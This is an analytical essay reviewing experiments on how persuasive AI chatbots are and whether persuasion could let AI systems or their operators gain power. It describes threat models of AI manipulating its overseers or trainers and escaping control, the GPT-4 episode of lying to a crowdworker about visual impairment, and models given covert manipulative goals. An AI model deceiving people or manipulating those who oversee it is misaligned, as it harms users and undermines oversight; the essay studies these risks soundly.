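# What measured AI persuasion shows about AI systems gaining power through manipulation

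## How persuasion is supposed to lead to power

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Most studies use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Typically, a paid participant has a short text conversation about a political issue. In such conversations, the best systems now shift people's stated views further than skilled humans do (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

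Some people infer from results like this one that if an AI system can out-argue an expert, then the system, or whoever runs it, could gain power by manipulating voters, officials or the staff who oversee it. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves raise the concern that a campaign with the best AI could beat a rival with the stronger case, and that a system with misaligned objectives could sway the people who audit it. The inference already has practical consequences, since AI companies and legislators have begun to write thresholds for harmful manipulation.

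The experiments measure movement on a rating scale, so drawing conclusions about power from them requires a long inference. Power here means lasting control over important decisions, and a path to power is a sequence of steps by which an AI system, or people using it, would gain that control. Persuasion can supply some of those steps, but whether it supplies enough depends on the path.

### What the experiments measure

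Persuasion can be fair or unfair, and manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. For example, a doctor who invents a drug shortage to rush a patient's decision is manipulating the patient, while one who explains the results of a drug trial is persuading fairly. Jones and Bergen (2024) use the words this way in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, though they note that some authors use "persuasion" only for the fair kind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, adds that manipulators often hide what they want.

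The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is typical. Each participant, recruited through an online platform, first rates agreement with a stance on one of ten British policy issues. The score is the average of three ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns the participant to a persuader or to a control group, which makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation that follows. The participant and the persuader exchange two to ten rounds of messages, typically six over about 14 minutes, and nobody tells the participant whether the persuader is human. Afterwards the participant answers the same questions again. Members of the control group also rate the stance twice, but they chat with an AI about something unpolitical in between.

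The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for where people started and which issue they discussed. Suppose both groups start at 50, the persuaded group ends at 62, and the control group ends at 52. The effect is 10 percentage points rather than 12, because the control group moved two points without any persuader.

Other researchers use a different control group, which changes what the measured effect means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a set of studies at Google DeepMind, gave its control group cards that argued for one side. Its results therefore show how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is a harder test than comparing the conversation with a chat about nothing in particular.

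In both designs, a change in a rating or a small donation after the conversation serves as a proxy for influence over decisions that matter. That influence cannot be measured directly, because it would be unethical to run a trial in which an AI tries to take control of a government ministry.

This procedure measures persuasion as a whole, so it can't show how much of the effect is due to manipulation. A persuader may cite a real statistic in one message, invent one in the next and appeal to guilt in the third, and the participant's final rating reflects all three. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI persuaders to rely on information, and the accuracy of that information varied widely between models. The line between fair argument and manipulation is also unclear. Jones and Bergen give the example of someone who picks only the true facts that support their case. Akbulut and colleagues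 set out to study manipulation but call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", because people may have changed their minds in response to manipulative messages, fair ones or both.

Researchers have to vary manipulation to isolate its effect, as Akbulut and colleagues did in a study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second version also had a covert goal but was told not to deceive. In the conversations on public policy, an AI judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Even so, the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded on policy.

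Elsewhere the tactics did seem to help. The manipulative version strengthened more people's existing leanings on investments and reversed more people's preferences between health supplements. Across the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion, while casting outsiders as a threat was associated with more. These results only weakly support the idea that manipulation is what makes AI persuasive. Both versions also hid their goal, so comparing them shows what the extra tactics add, not how hidden persuasion compares with open argument.

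The experiments are relevant to power even if they measure fair argument rather than manipulation, because fair argument can also influence votes and budgets. But fair argument helps only someone who has a good case, and opponents can answer it. Skill at manipulation would help with any aim, including aims that people would reject if they knew about them.

### People using AI, and AI with its own aims

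Jones and Bergen separate misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the system causes harm that no one intended. The two cases need different evidence.

People who use AI already have aims, money, legal standing and allies, so what matters is how much AI adds to the advertisers, canvassers and lobbyists they could hire anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways it could concentrate power. The advantage could go to whoever deploys the best systems, probably actors who are already rich. Or it could go to the companies that build the systems, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access. They add that cheap advocacy might help small charities and grassroots groups compete with better-funded rivals, so AI could either concentrate power or spread it.

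An AI system whose training left it pursuing goals that its developers did not choose would need more than the ability to persuade. It would have to reach its targets through channels that its operator controls, avoid notice, and find people or other software to turn agreement into control. When researchers instruct a model to persuade people and it succeeds, they learn that it can, but not whether it would ever start such a campaign unprompted.

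The reasons for thinking that AI systems might gain power through persuasion are theoretical. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "social manipulation" among six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* gives its uses as escaping human control, getting support and encouraging courses of action that the AI favours. Jones and Bergen add the more mundane reason that persuasion helps with almost any task, because a model can get a person to do part of the work and because a persuasive answer can raise the human ratings that developers train models on, whether or not the answer is good.

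### Four paths and what each requires

Four paths recur in this literature. The table lists roughly what each would require, inferred from what the path has to achieve. Nobody has measured these requirements.

| Path | People to move | For how long | Cost to each person | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting mass opinion | Thousands to millions | Until the vote, and again at later votes | Low: a vote or a stated view | Rival campaigns and their AI, news media, friends |
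| Winning over decision-makers | One to a few hundred | Until the decision takes effect, longer if others can reverse it | Often high: career, reputation, legal liability | Advisers, lawyers, rival lobbyists, formal procedure |
| Recruiting people to act for the system | One to thousands | One errand, or years of service | From minutes of paid work to a prison sentence | Police, online platforms, relatives, second thoughts |
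| Persuading those who train or oversee the system | A handful | Seconds for a rating, weeks or more for a release | Low for approving an answer, high for breaking a security rule | Colleagues, second reviewers, logs, automated monitors |

**Mass opinion** is the path the experiments most resemble, because they test ordinary members of the public on political issues. In a two-candidate race at 51 to 49, slightly more than one voter in a hundred has to switch sides. In an electorate of 30 million, that is about 300,000 people. The persuader must reach many times that number, because most people who hear a good argument do not change their vote, and someone whose agreement rises from 30 to 40 still disagrees. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, argue that AI could talk to millions of people at once, without waiting for ideas to spread from person to person, and that political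 institutions may not be ready for such a fast shift. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that if both sides have the tools, their effects may cancel out.

An AI with its own aims gains little from an election result unless the winners will act for it, so it still depends on individual people with authority.

Persuading a few decision-makers can matter more than persuading a million voters, and a false belief need not last if the act it produces is hard to undo. Jones and Bergen cite an employee of the engineering firm Arup who sent $25 million to criminals after they used generative AI to pose as the firm's chief financial officer. The deception only had to last until the employee sent the money. However, the criminals relied on impersonation, which the standard experiment does not test, and they gained money but no continuing say in how Arup runs. More people usually have to approve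 a law or a large public contract, and any of them can stop it.

**Recruitment** depends on unusual people, so an average effect is a poor guide to it. A recruiter can search for the rare person who is willing instead of persuading the typical one. If one person in 10,000 would run serious risks for a chatbot, a system that talks with ten million people could find a thousand of them, even though an experiment with a few thousand participants would probably find none. The best-known example involved only a small favour. During testing, OpenAI's GPT-4 sought a crowdworker's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs, and claimed to be visually impaired when the worker asked why. Jones and Bergen also describe a case that would demand far more of recruits, in which a criminal group uses language models to recruit and manage people much as intelligence services handle agents,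 but they present it as a possibility and not as something anyone has observed.

**Trainers and overseers** are the smallest group, and persuasion can reach them in two ways. The first requires no plan by the model. Evaluators reward answers that seem helpful, so training can favour answers that only look right and make the model more convincing to the people who check it. The second comes from an old thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a confined AI persuades its developers to connect it to the internet. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats influence over a person as a weak link in several other risks, including loss of control and the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

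Persuading one overseer is not enough for an AI system to gain power if others can overrule that person. In 2022 Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. As Burtell and Woodside recount, Lemoine came to believe that the system was sentient. The model had changed its examiner's mind, but his supervisor dismissed the claim, Google placed him on leave, and LaMDA gained nothing.

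### How the argument developed

The early arguments came before most of the experiments, and they predicted something slower than a takeover by a highly persuasive AI. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020) describes six kinds of tool. Four are close to ordinary technology: analysers that refine propaganda, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and coaches that tell a human persuader what to say. The other two are drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs that would reliably sway an AI but presumably not a person.

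Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation and expected gradual progress, with defences improving too. Kokotajlo mainly predicted a modest decline in society's ability to reason collectively, along with fewer and stronger ideologies, because the groups with the most money and data would get the best tools. Kokotajlo thought the tools would outpace the defences because language models were improving fast, software could now measure opinions cheaply, and a system that learns from millions of conversations gets feedback far sooner than any past propagandist did. Even a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed would, on this view, matter a lot. The link to power is indirect, in that a society that reasons worse is slower to notice the dangers of AI and may pass the point where it can still reduce them. Kokotajlo put a 5% chance on this problem being more important than AI alignment,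 the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

A year later, *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes 2021), which draws heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, turned the worry into testable definitions. Persuasion would be "highly competent" if a person who was warned that an AI may lie and manipulate, and then talked with it for as long as they liked, had about an even chance of trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. Two "moderately competent" versions take longer. In one, a companion bot would influence a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner does. In the other, an assistant bot would become the adviser that a person trusts over friends and allows to filter the news.

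Barnes estimated the chance that each would become technically possible well before AI could make long-range strategic plans, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. The estimates were 15% for the first and 30% for each of the others, and Barnes called them "very made-up". Barnes thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of ordinary alignment failure.

The reasoning behind those odds is still useful. Barnes argued that evolution should have made people hard for strangers to manipulate, and that political persuasion through brief contact had a poor record. Only about 5% of Americans changed their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Friends and spouses probably influence people far more, but their time is scarce, while an AI could spend unlimited time with people. Training an AI to persuade also looked easy. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute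 conversations, each ending with a question about what the person now thinks. Barnes recognized that the answers are a flawed training signal, because what people say they believe right after a conversation may not be what they actually believe or will act on.

Experiments have since weakened the first of these premises. Studies of AI conversation have reported shifts of ten points or more in stated attitudes, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), and many of those conversations were short and with an unfamiliar AI. The studies have not tested any of Barnes's three definitions, all of which concern trust or attachment that lasts beyond the conversation. They also reveal little about the five-year scenarios in the same essay, though the five years have now passed. In the pessimistic scenario, 30% of young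 single people talk regularly with an AI companion; in the central one, people are tied to assistants that have learned to flatter their existing opinions. In a comment on the essay, Kokotajlo thought even the moderate definitions too exotic and described a plainer danger for 2026, which conversation experiments would also miss: censorship a hundred times cheaper, and partisan media with twice the effect per hour.

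Burtell and Woodside linked the argument more closely to loss of control. Their definition of AI persuasion doesn't require intent, so LaMDA's effect on Lemoine counts. They expected persuasive power to shift towards actors with AI expertise, money, data and few legal restraints. They argued that AI has advantages in persuasion because it can draft many replies and send the best one, never tires, and has no reputation to protect. It also has handicaps, since it lacks a body and many people distrust new technology. In their central scenario, AI systems become more persuasive than, for instance, 99% of humans, and machines hold most of society's persuasive power. People's beliefs would then depend on the few who run the systems, or on whatever the systems' incentives favour.

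The first condition may already hold in short text conversations. The second is about how much of the persuasion people encounter in everyday life comes from AI, which no contest between an AI and a debater can measure.

### What a result has to pass

A persuasion result becomes evidence about one of the four paths if it passes a series of checks. Some claims need further evidence. Showing that manipulation caused the result requires a study that varied the use of manipulation, and showing that an AI would manipulate people to gain power for itself requires evidence that it is inclined to do so as well as able.

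1. **Size.** The effect has to be large enough for the path in question. Ten points on an agreement scale might decide a close referendum, or might change no votes at all.
2. **Comparison.** An effect measured against an unpolitical chat says what persuasion does. What AI adds is the gap between it and the human campaigner, adviser or fraudster who would otherwise have made the attempt.
3. **Duration and opposition.** The change has to last until the person acts, and to survive whatever the other side says in the meantime. An election demands more here than an irreversible payment does.
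4. **Occurrence outside paid studies.** People must meet the persuader in ordinary life and keep listening. Few experiments look at this; in one, researchers posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its users. According to the law blog Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, that international report found measurable belief change in experiments but little evidence of manipulation at scale.
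5. **Costly action.** Effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always correspond. Recruitment depends on this check more than any other path, since a recruit who merely agrees is of no use.
6. **The right people.** Most participants are members of the public talking once with a stranger. Officials and AI developers have advisers, colleagues and professional reasons for suspicion, and some of them may also work with the same AI system every day for years.

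## Reading the size of a measured effect

The size of a persuasive effect depends on who the participants are and what the control group did, so a report on one set of experiments can accurately give the effect as 9 points, 15 points or more than 26.

### The Levers study

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports all three of those figures. The researchers had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. The procedure was much the same as in the later contest between AI and expert humans, which Kobi Hackenburg also led, but the conversations in this study were shorter, averaging nine minutes. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

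The study collected 76,977 responses, as a correction in February 2026 made clear. Many accounts give this as the number of participants, but there were fewer, because one person could have more than one conversation. Two responses from the same person are weaker evidence than responses from two people.

The average effect was 9.4 points across the conditions tested, and 15.2 among participants who initially disagreed with the position. The researchers also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the AI model, training and strategy used. In those, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among participants who had initially disagreed. A journalist could report any of these four figures as the effect of AI persuasion, but the 26.5 describes the best available settings applied to the people whose views had the most room to change.

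Much of the effect doesn't depend on conversation. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same AI instead of talking with it. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading its message did. That is a gain of 41%, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. For GPT-4.5, the gain was 3.6 points, or 52%. Conversation is clearly more persuasive, but roughly two-thirds of its effect comes from being exposed to a competent one-sided argument.

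The rest of the study asks which changes, or levers, make a model more persuasive.

| What the researchers varied | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Training for persuasion, on open models | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
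| Training for persuasion, on models from the leading companies | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Persuasion training is a form of post-training, which is any training after a model has learned from its initial mass of text. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. A simpler method, training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations, did not make them significantly more persuasive.

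The study's best-known findings are that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Both are relative increases in an effect of only several points. The 27% is a rise from 8.3 points to 10.6. The 51% matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. The same post-training method added much less to models that companies had already trained heavily, so the 51% is a poor guide to how much it would add to a leading chatbot.

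The personalisation result shows that an effect can be detectable without being large. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, party and other details. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 0.64. The sample was large enough to distinguish the gain from zero, but the gain is small. This is evidence against the common fear that AI persuades mainly by tailoring arguments to each voter's profile, at least in a single conversation with a stranger.

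Greater scale alone looks like a slow way to make models more persuasive, since the fitted trend predicts only 3.2 more points from a hundredfold increase in computing power. But post-training made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the largest companies would not stop someone seeking power from training a small model this way.

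### The cost in accuracy

The researchers also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models had made. It rated 81% of them as more accurate than not, and its ratings on a sample agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

Claims were less accurate where persuasion was stronger. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, the models made about 22 claims each, and 30% of them were inaccurate. In the average condition, they made fewer than six claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate.

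A model that tries to make 20 claims in nine minutes may make false ones because it runs out of reliable ones. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, offers this as a possible explanation. Two results favour it over the explanation that falsehoods persuade better than facts. Conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A large Llama model was also no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

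Whichever explanation is right, someone who trains a model purely to win arguments may unintentionally make it produce more false claims. Fact-checking will not catch every misleading argument. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior author of the study, points out that arguments containing only accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

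### Elections and campaign advertisements

Most people have thought more about a presidential candidate than about a typical policy proposal. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion about candidates in three national elections. In the American experiment, about two months before the 2024 vote, 2,306 people had a three-round conversation with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved by about 3 points on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump.

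The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. Among people who talked with the pro-Harris AI, the share choosing Harris was 2.1 percentage points higher than before. The pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. Effects were larger in the 2025 Canadian election, where Mark Carney's share rose by 5.0 points among people who talked with the AI supporting him, and Pierre Poilievre's rose by 7.2 points among those who talked with the AI supporting him. In Canada and in that year's Polish presidential election, voting intentions shifted by roughly 10 points among people who had not supported the AI's candidate. The largest effects were in a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, where support moved by about 10 to 23 points, depending on the group.

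These figures don't show whether a campaign would do better with AI than with its usual advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made that comparison in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, a conversation with AI raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a 43-second campaign video.

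The second comparison is less reliable. AI raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points, but a technical fault replaced the matching video advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used a result from their earlier experiment. The advertisement's effect there was 9.7 points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. AI was therefore 1.4 times as effective as the advertisement, or 2.3 times with the adjustment.

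The short video moved views by 13.5 points in the experiment, but after a long line of research on the "minimal effects" of campaign advertising, nobody expects a 43-second video to move a real electorate that far. The experiment measured views on one issue moments after the video ended, which probably enlarged the effects of both the video and the AI. A campaign can learn more from comparing the two effects than from either number alone, although the video took under a minute to watch and the AI conversation lasted several minutes.

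In the second experiment, every participant heard arguments against their own position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of them to the other side, after subtracting the control group's rate, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6%, Gemini 3 at 14.7% and Grok 4 at 11.8%. Standard errors, which measure the typical size of chance error in an estimate, were 3 to 5 points, too large to separate models ranked next to each other. The gap between Claude and Grok is clearer on the minimum wage alone, where they moved 16.7% and 10.7%, with standard errors of 1.4 points. Newer models have since replaced all four.

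Chen and colleagues conclude that gains in general ability have made models much more persuasive, because their earlier experiment with an older Claude model found no significant advantage over advertisements. The timing fits, but the companies changed many things between versions, and the Levers study found that post-training can matter more than scale. The two studies also differ on whether telling a model to supply evidence makes it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction as the Levers study and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. The 27% gain from prompting in the Levers study may therefore not hold for later models.

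### What a ten-point shift can mean

An average change in opinion doesn't show how much each person moved. Suppose 100 people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. If a conversation raises the average rating by 10 points, we can't tell from that alone how many people became supporters.

| Where people start | How they move | People who change sides |
|---|---|---|
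| 50 people at 10, 50 people at 90 | Everyone rises by 10 | 0 |
| 50 people at 10, 50 people at 90 | 20 opponents jump from 10 to 60, nobody else moves | 20 |
| A bell curve around 30 | Everyone rises by 10 | About 13 |
| A bell curve around 50 | Everyone rises by 10 | About 16 |
| All 100 people at 45 | Everyone rises by 10 | 100 |

The bell curves assume a standard deviation of 25 points and leave out the few people they would place beyond the ends of the scale. An average rise of 10 points can also include people who moved away from the persuader. If 60 of 100 people rise by 20 points, 20 fall by 10 and 20 don't change, the average rises by 10.

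How useful persuasion is for gaining power depends on whom it moves and how far. A campaign in a close referendum gains most from small shifts among people near the middle, while a recruiter needs the few people whose views shift a lot.

Researchers often convert effects to standard deviations to compare studies that use different scales. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point shift is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD. In the polarised group in the first row, where the standard deviation is 40, the same shift is only 0.25 SD. Some researchers instead divide by the spread left after accounting for each person's starting view, which can inflate the result. If starting and final ratings have a correlation of 0.8, that spread is 15 points instead of 25, and the same 10-point shift becomes 0.67 SD.

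Similar shifts in average ratings can produce different changes in how many people support or oppose a policy. Chen and colleagues scored the same answers both on a five-point scale and as a share of people. On immigration, the average rating moved by 0.57 of a scale step. The scale spans four steps, so that equals about 14 points out of 100, and the share of supporters rose by 20 percentage points. On the minimum wage, a similar shift of 13 points raised the share of opponents by only 14 percentage points. The difference is probably due to where people began. Their average rating of the immigration policy, which concerned tuition, was 2.8 out of 5, close to the middle. Their average for the higher minimum wage was about 4.2, so many had to cross most of the scale before they counted as opponents. In the American election, votes moved less than preferences did, with a shift of about 3 points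 in preference yielding about 2 points of votes.

At those rates, a 10-point shift would lead roughly 7 to 14 people in every 100 to switch sides. This estimate is based on three cases and assumes that the number of people who switch stays proportional to the size of the shift.

In the earlier example of a 51 to 49 race with 30 million voters, about 300,000 switched votes would decide the result. If every 100 conversations won 2 votes, as in the American experiment, the campaign would need about 15 million conversations. If it won 10 votes from every 100 opponents it talked to, as in Canada and Poland, it would need about 3 million, or one with a fifth of the rival's supporters. Both estimates favor the campaign, because they assume that every gained vote comes from the rival, that people vote as they said they would right after the conversation, and that the rival doesn't use AI too.

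### How the number can mislead

The choice of control group can change an effect by a third without any change in what the AI did. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre AI raised his vote share by 7.2 points from before the conversation to after it. The difference between people who talked to that AI and people who talked to the pro-Carney AI was 9.8 points, because the second group had moved the opposite way. The larger figure is a reasonable measure of what happens if one side's AI reaches voters instead of the other's, but it is too high as a measure of what a single AI does.

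A control group that does very little raises another problem. Chen and colleagues showed their control group a half-minute nonpolitical video or, because of the fault, a blank page, while the chatbot conversations could last more than eight minutes. Part of the difference between the groups may come from spending that long thinking about the issue. People who talked with a chatbot were also more likely to leave before the final question (1.4% to 2% left, compared with 0.25% of the control group). If the people who left were the ones the AI had annoyed, the average effect is slightly too high. The Levers study had a similar problem, but its main results held in a second analysis that assumed everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

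Weak opinions are easier to move than strong ones, and many of the 707 British issues were probably new to the people discussing them. A large effect on an obscure proposal is therefore poor evidence of how much AI could change opinions of a famous candidate. Lin and colleagues found a larger effect on opinions about psychedelics than about Trump, and suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. People who were more involved in politics also moved less. However, weak opinions cannot explain all the large effects, since immigration and the minimum wage are familiar issues, and the Canadian and Polish elections were widely covered national contests. Effects of several points or more seem possible on issues people know and care about, but the American result is a better guide to a contest between two very well-known politicians.

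Ceiling effects, by contrast, make persuasion look weaker than it is. Someone who already rates a candidate at 100 cannot go higher, however good the argument. In the American experiment, the typical Trump supporter was already 100% certain to vote. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, the gap in intended turnout between those who talked to the pro-Trump AI and those who talked to the pro-Harris AI was 4.0 points, compared with 0.8 points among those who started at 100.

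Researchers can deal with this by reporting opponents separately, as both large studies did, but they also need a control group, because people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time, even if nobody has talked to them. Movement near the ends of the scale may also not matter much. In the peer review file of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee objected that a move from 100 to 98 is not a meaningful concession. The authors replied with the vote-choice results, which count only people who would vote differently.

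Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. An ordinary control group doesn't fix this, because its members get no hint of which answer that is. Accounts differ on what people in the election experiments knew. According to Nature Asia (2025), they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers told the referees that the instructions described a study of how humans and AI interact and called the AI neutral. Either way, after three rounds of the AI praising one candidate, participants could tell which candidate it was promoting.

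The best reply to the politeness objection comes from comparing AIs that argue for the same candidate. When Lin and colleagues stopped the pro-Poilievre AI from using facts and evidence, its effect on his vote share fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. Both versions supported Poilievre, so politeness alone should have moved people about equally. Part of the effect also lasted for weeks, by which time people had less reason to be polite. Politeness could still account for some or all of the remaining 2.5 points, and perhaps a similar amount in other studies, but it is hard to see how it could account for most of the effect. This reply is weaker if an AI barred from giving facts also argues so badly that people feel less obliged to agree, which may have happened here.

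Calling the AI neutral may have raised the effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT persuaded participants less if they had first heard that it was politically biased. A chatbot that openly belongs to a party would probably be less persuasive than the ones in these experiments, so a campaign has a reason to hide that the chatbot is its own.

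## Comparing AI with human persuaders

If a campaign's volunteers already move people by nine points, an AI that moves them by ten adds little. Between 2024 and 2026, some studies found AI less persuasive than humans, some found it about equally persuasive, and others found it several points more persuasive. Better models explain part of the variation, but the result also depends on which humans the AI competes against, what they earn for succeeding, and whether the medium lets the AI use its speed.

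### Early results near parity

The first comparisons did not clearly favour AI. Jones and Bergen describe a set of persuasion tests by Phuong and colleagues in which only one task had a human baseline, and the models did significantly worse than people on that task.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants argue an assigned side in ten-minute text debates against either GPT-4 or another participant. The debates covered 30 American political and social questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When debates in which GPT-4 had this information were paired with debates between two humans, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the pairs that weren't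 ties. Without the information, its lead over human opponents was too small to distinguish from chance.

Jones and Bergen took this to mean that personalisation was crucial, but a correction has since weakened that reading. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed a calculation error and found no statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. A gap at least as large as the one they measured would turn up about 7% of the time even if personal data made no difference. The corrected result fits better with the Levers study, where personalisation added less than half a point.

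The human debaters in that experiment were ordinary participants with little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, argued that unmotivated opponents can make AI look better than it is, so they paid both the human persuaders and the people being persuaded. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the software picked an answer, which was wrong about half the time, and a persuader, either human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for it in a chat with the quiz taker. Human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose that answer.

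When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. These figures overstate the influence of both, since people who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right and many needed no persuading towards a correct answer. The change in accuracy relative to people working alone is more informative. Accuracy fell by 15.1 points when Claude argued for wrong answers and by 7.8 points when humans did. It rose by 12.2 points when Claude argued for right answers and by 7.8 points when humans did.

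A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a less clear result. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek about 63% of the time and humans about 59%, which is not a significant difference, though DeepSeek led when arguing for wrong answers (35% to 28%). The follow-up reused the human results from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning quiz takers to DeepSeek or a human, so differences between the two samples could hide or exaggerate a gap.

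By the end of 2025, AI and human persuaders were nearly tied on average across studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-4 debates and the Claude quiz. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that difference would be half a point. But results varied far more between studies than chance would explain, so the average describes few of them well.

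This is a fair summary of the older evidence but a poor guide to current systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Several formats also held AI back by giving it little chance to benefit from writing quickly. In seven of the comparisons, people read a single message instead of having a conversation, and most of those messages had fewer than 200 words. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so the humans wrote more than it did.

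### The contest with expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues, who released their results in June 2026 and revised them in November, removed that restriction and recruited much better human persuaders. Their four studies cover 18,978 conversations in which humans or AI tried to persuade a total of 6,923 people. Three of the studies measured attitudes to British policies. The fourth measured donations to charity, where AI also beat professional fundraisers. The studies used six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

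| Human persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
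| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid preparation in total, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 members of the public who held 9,475 conversations over four rounds of a separate contest. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues by voting for the positions they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the random laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus that increased with their effect relative to the AI's and averaged about £8 per conversation.

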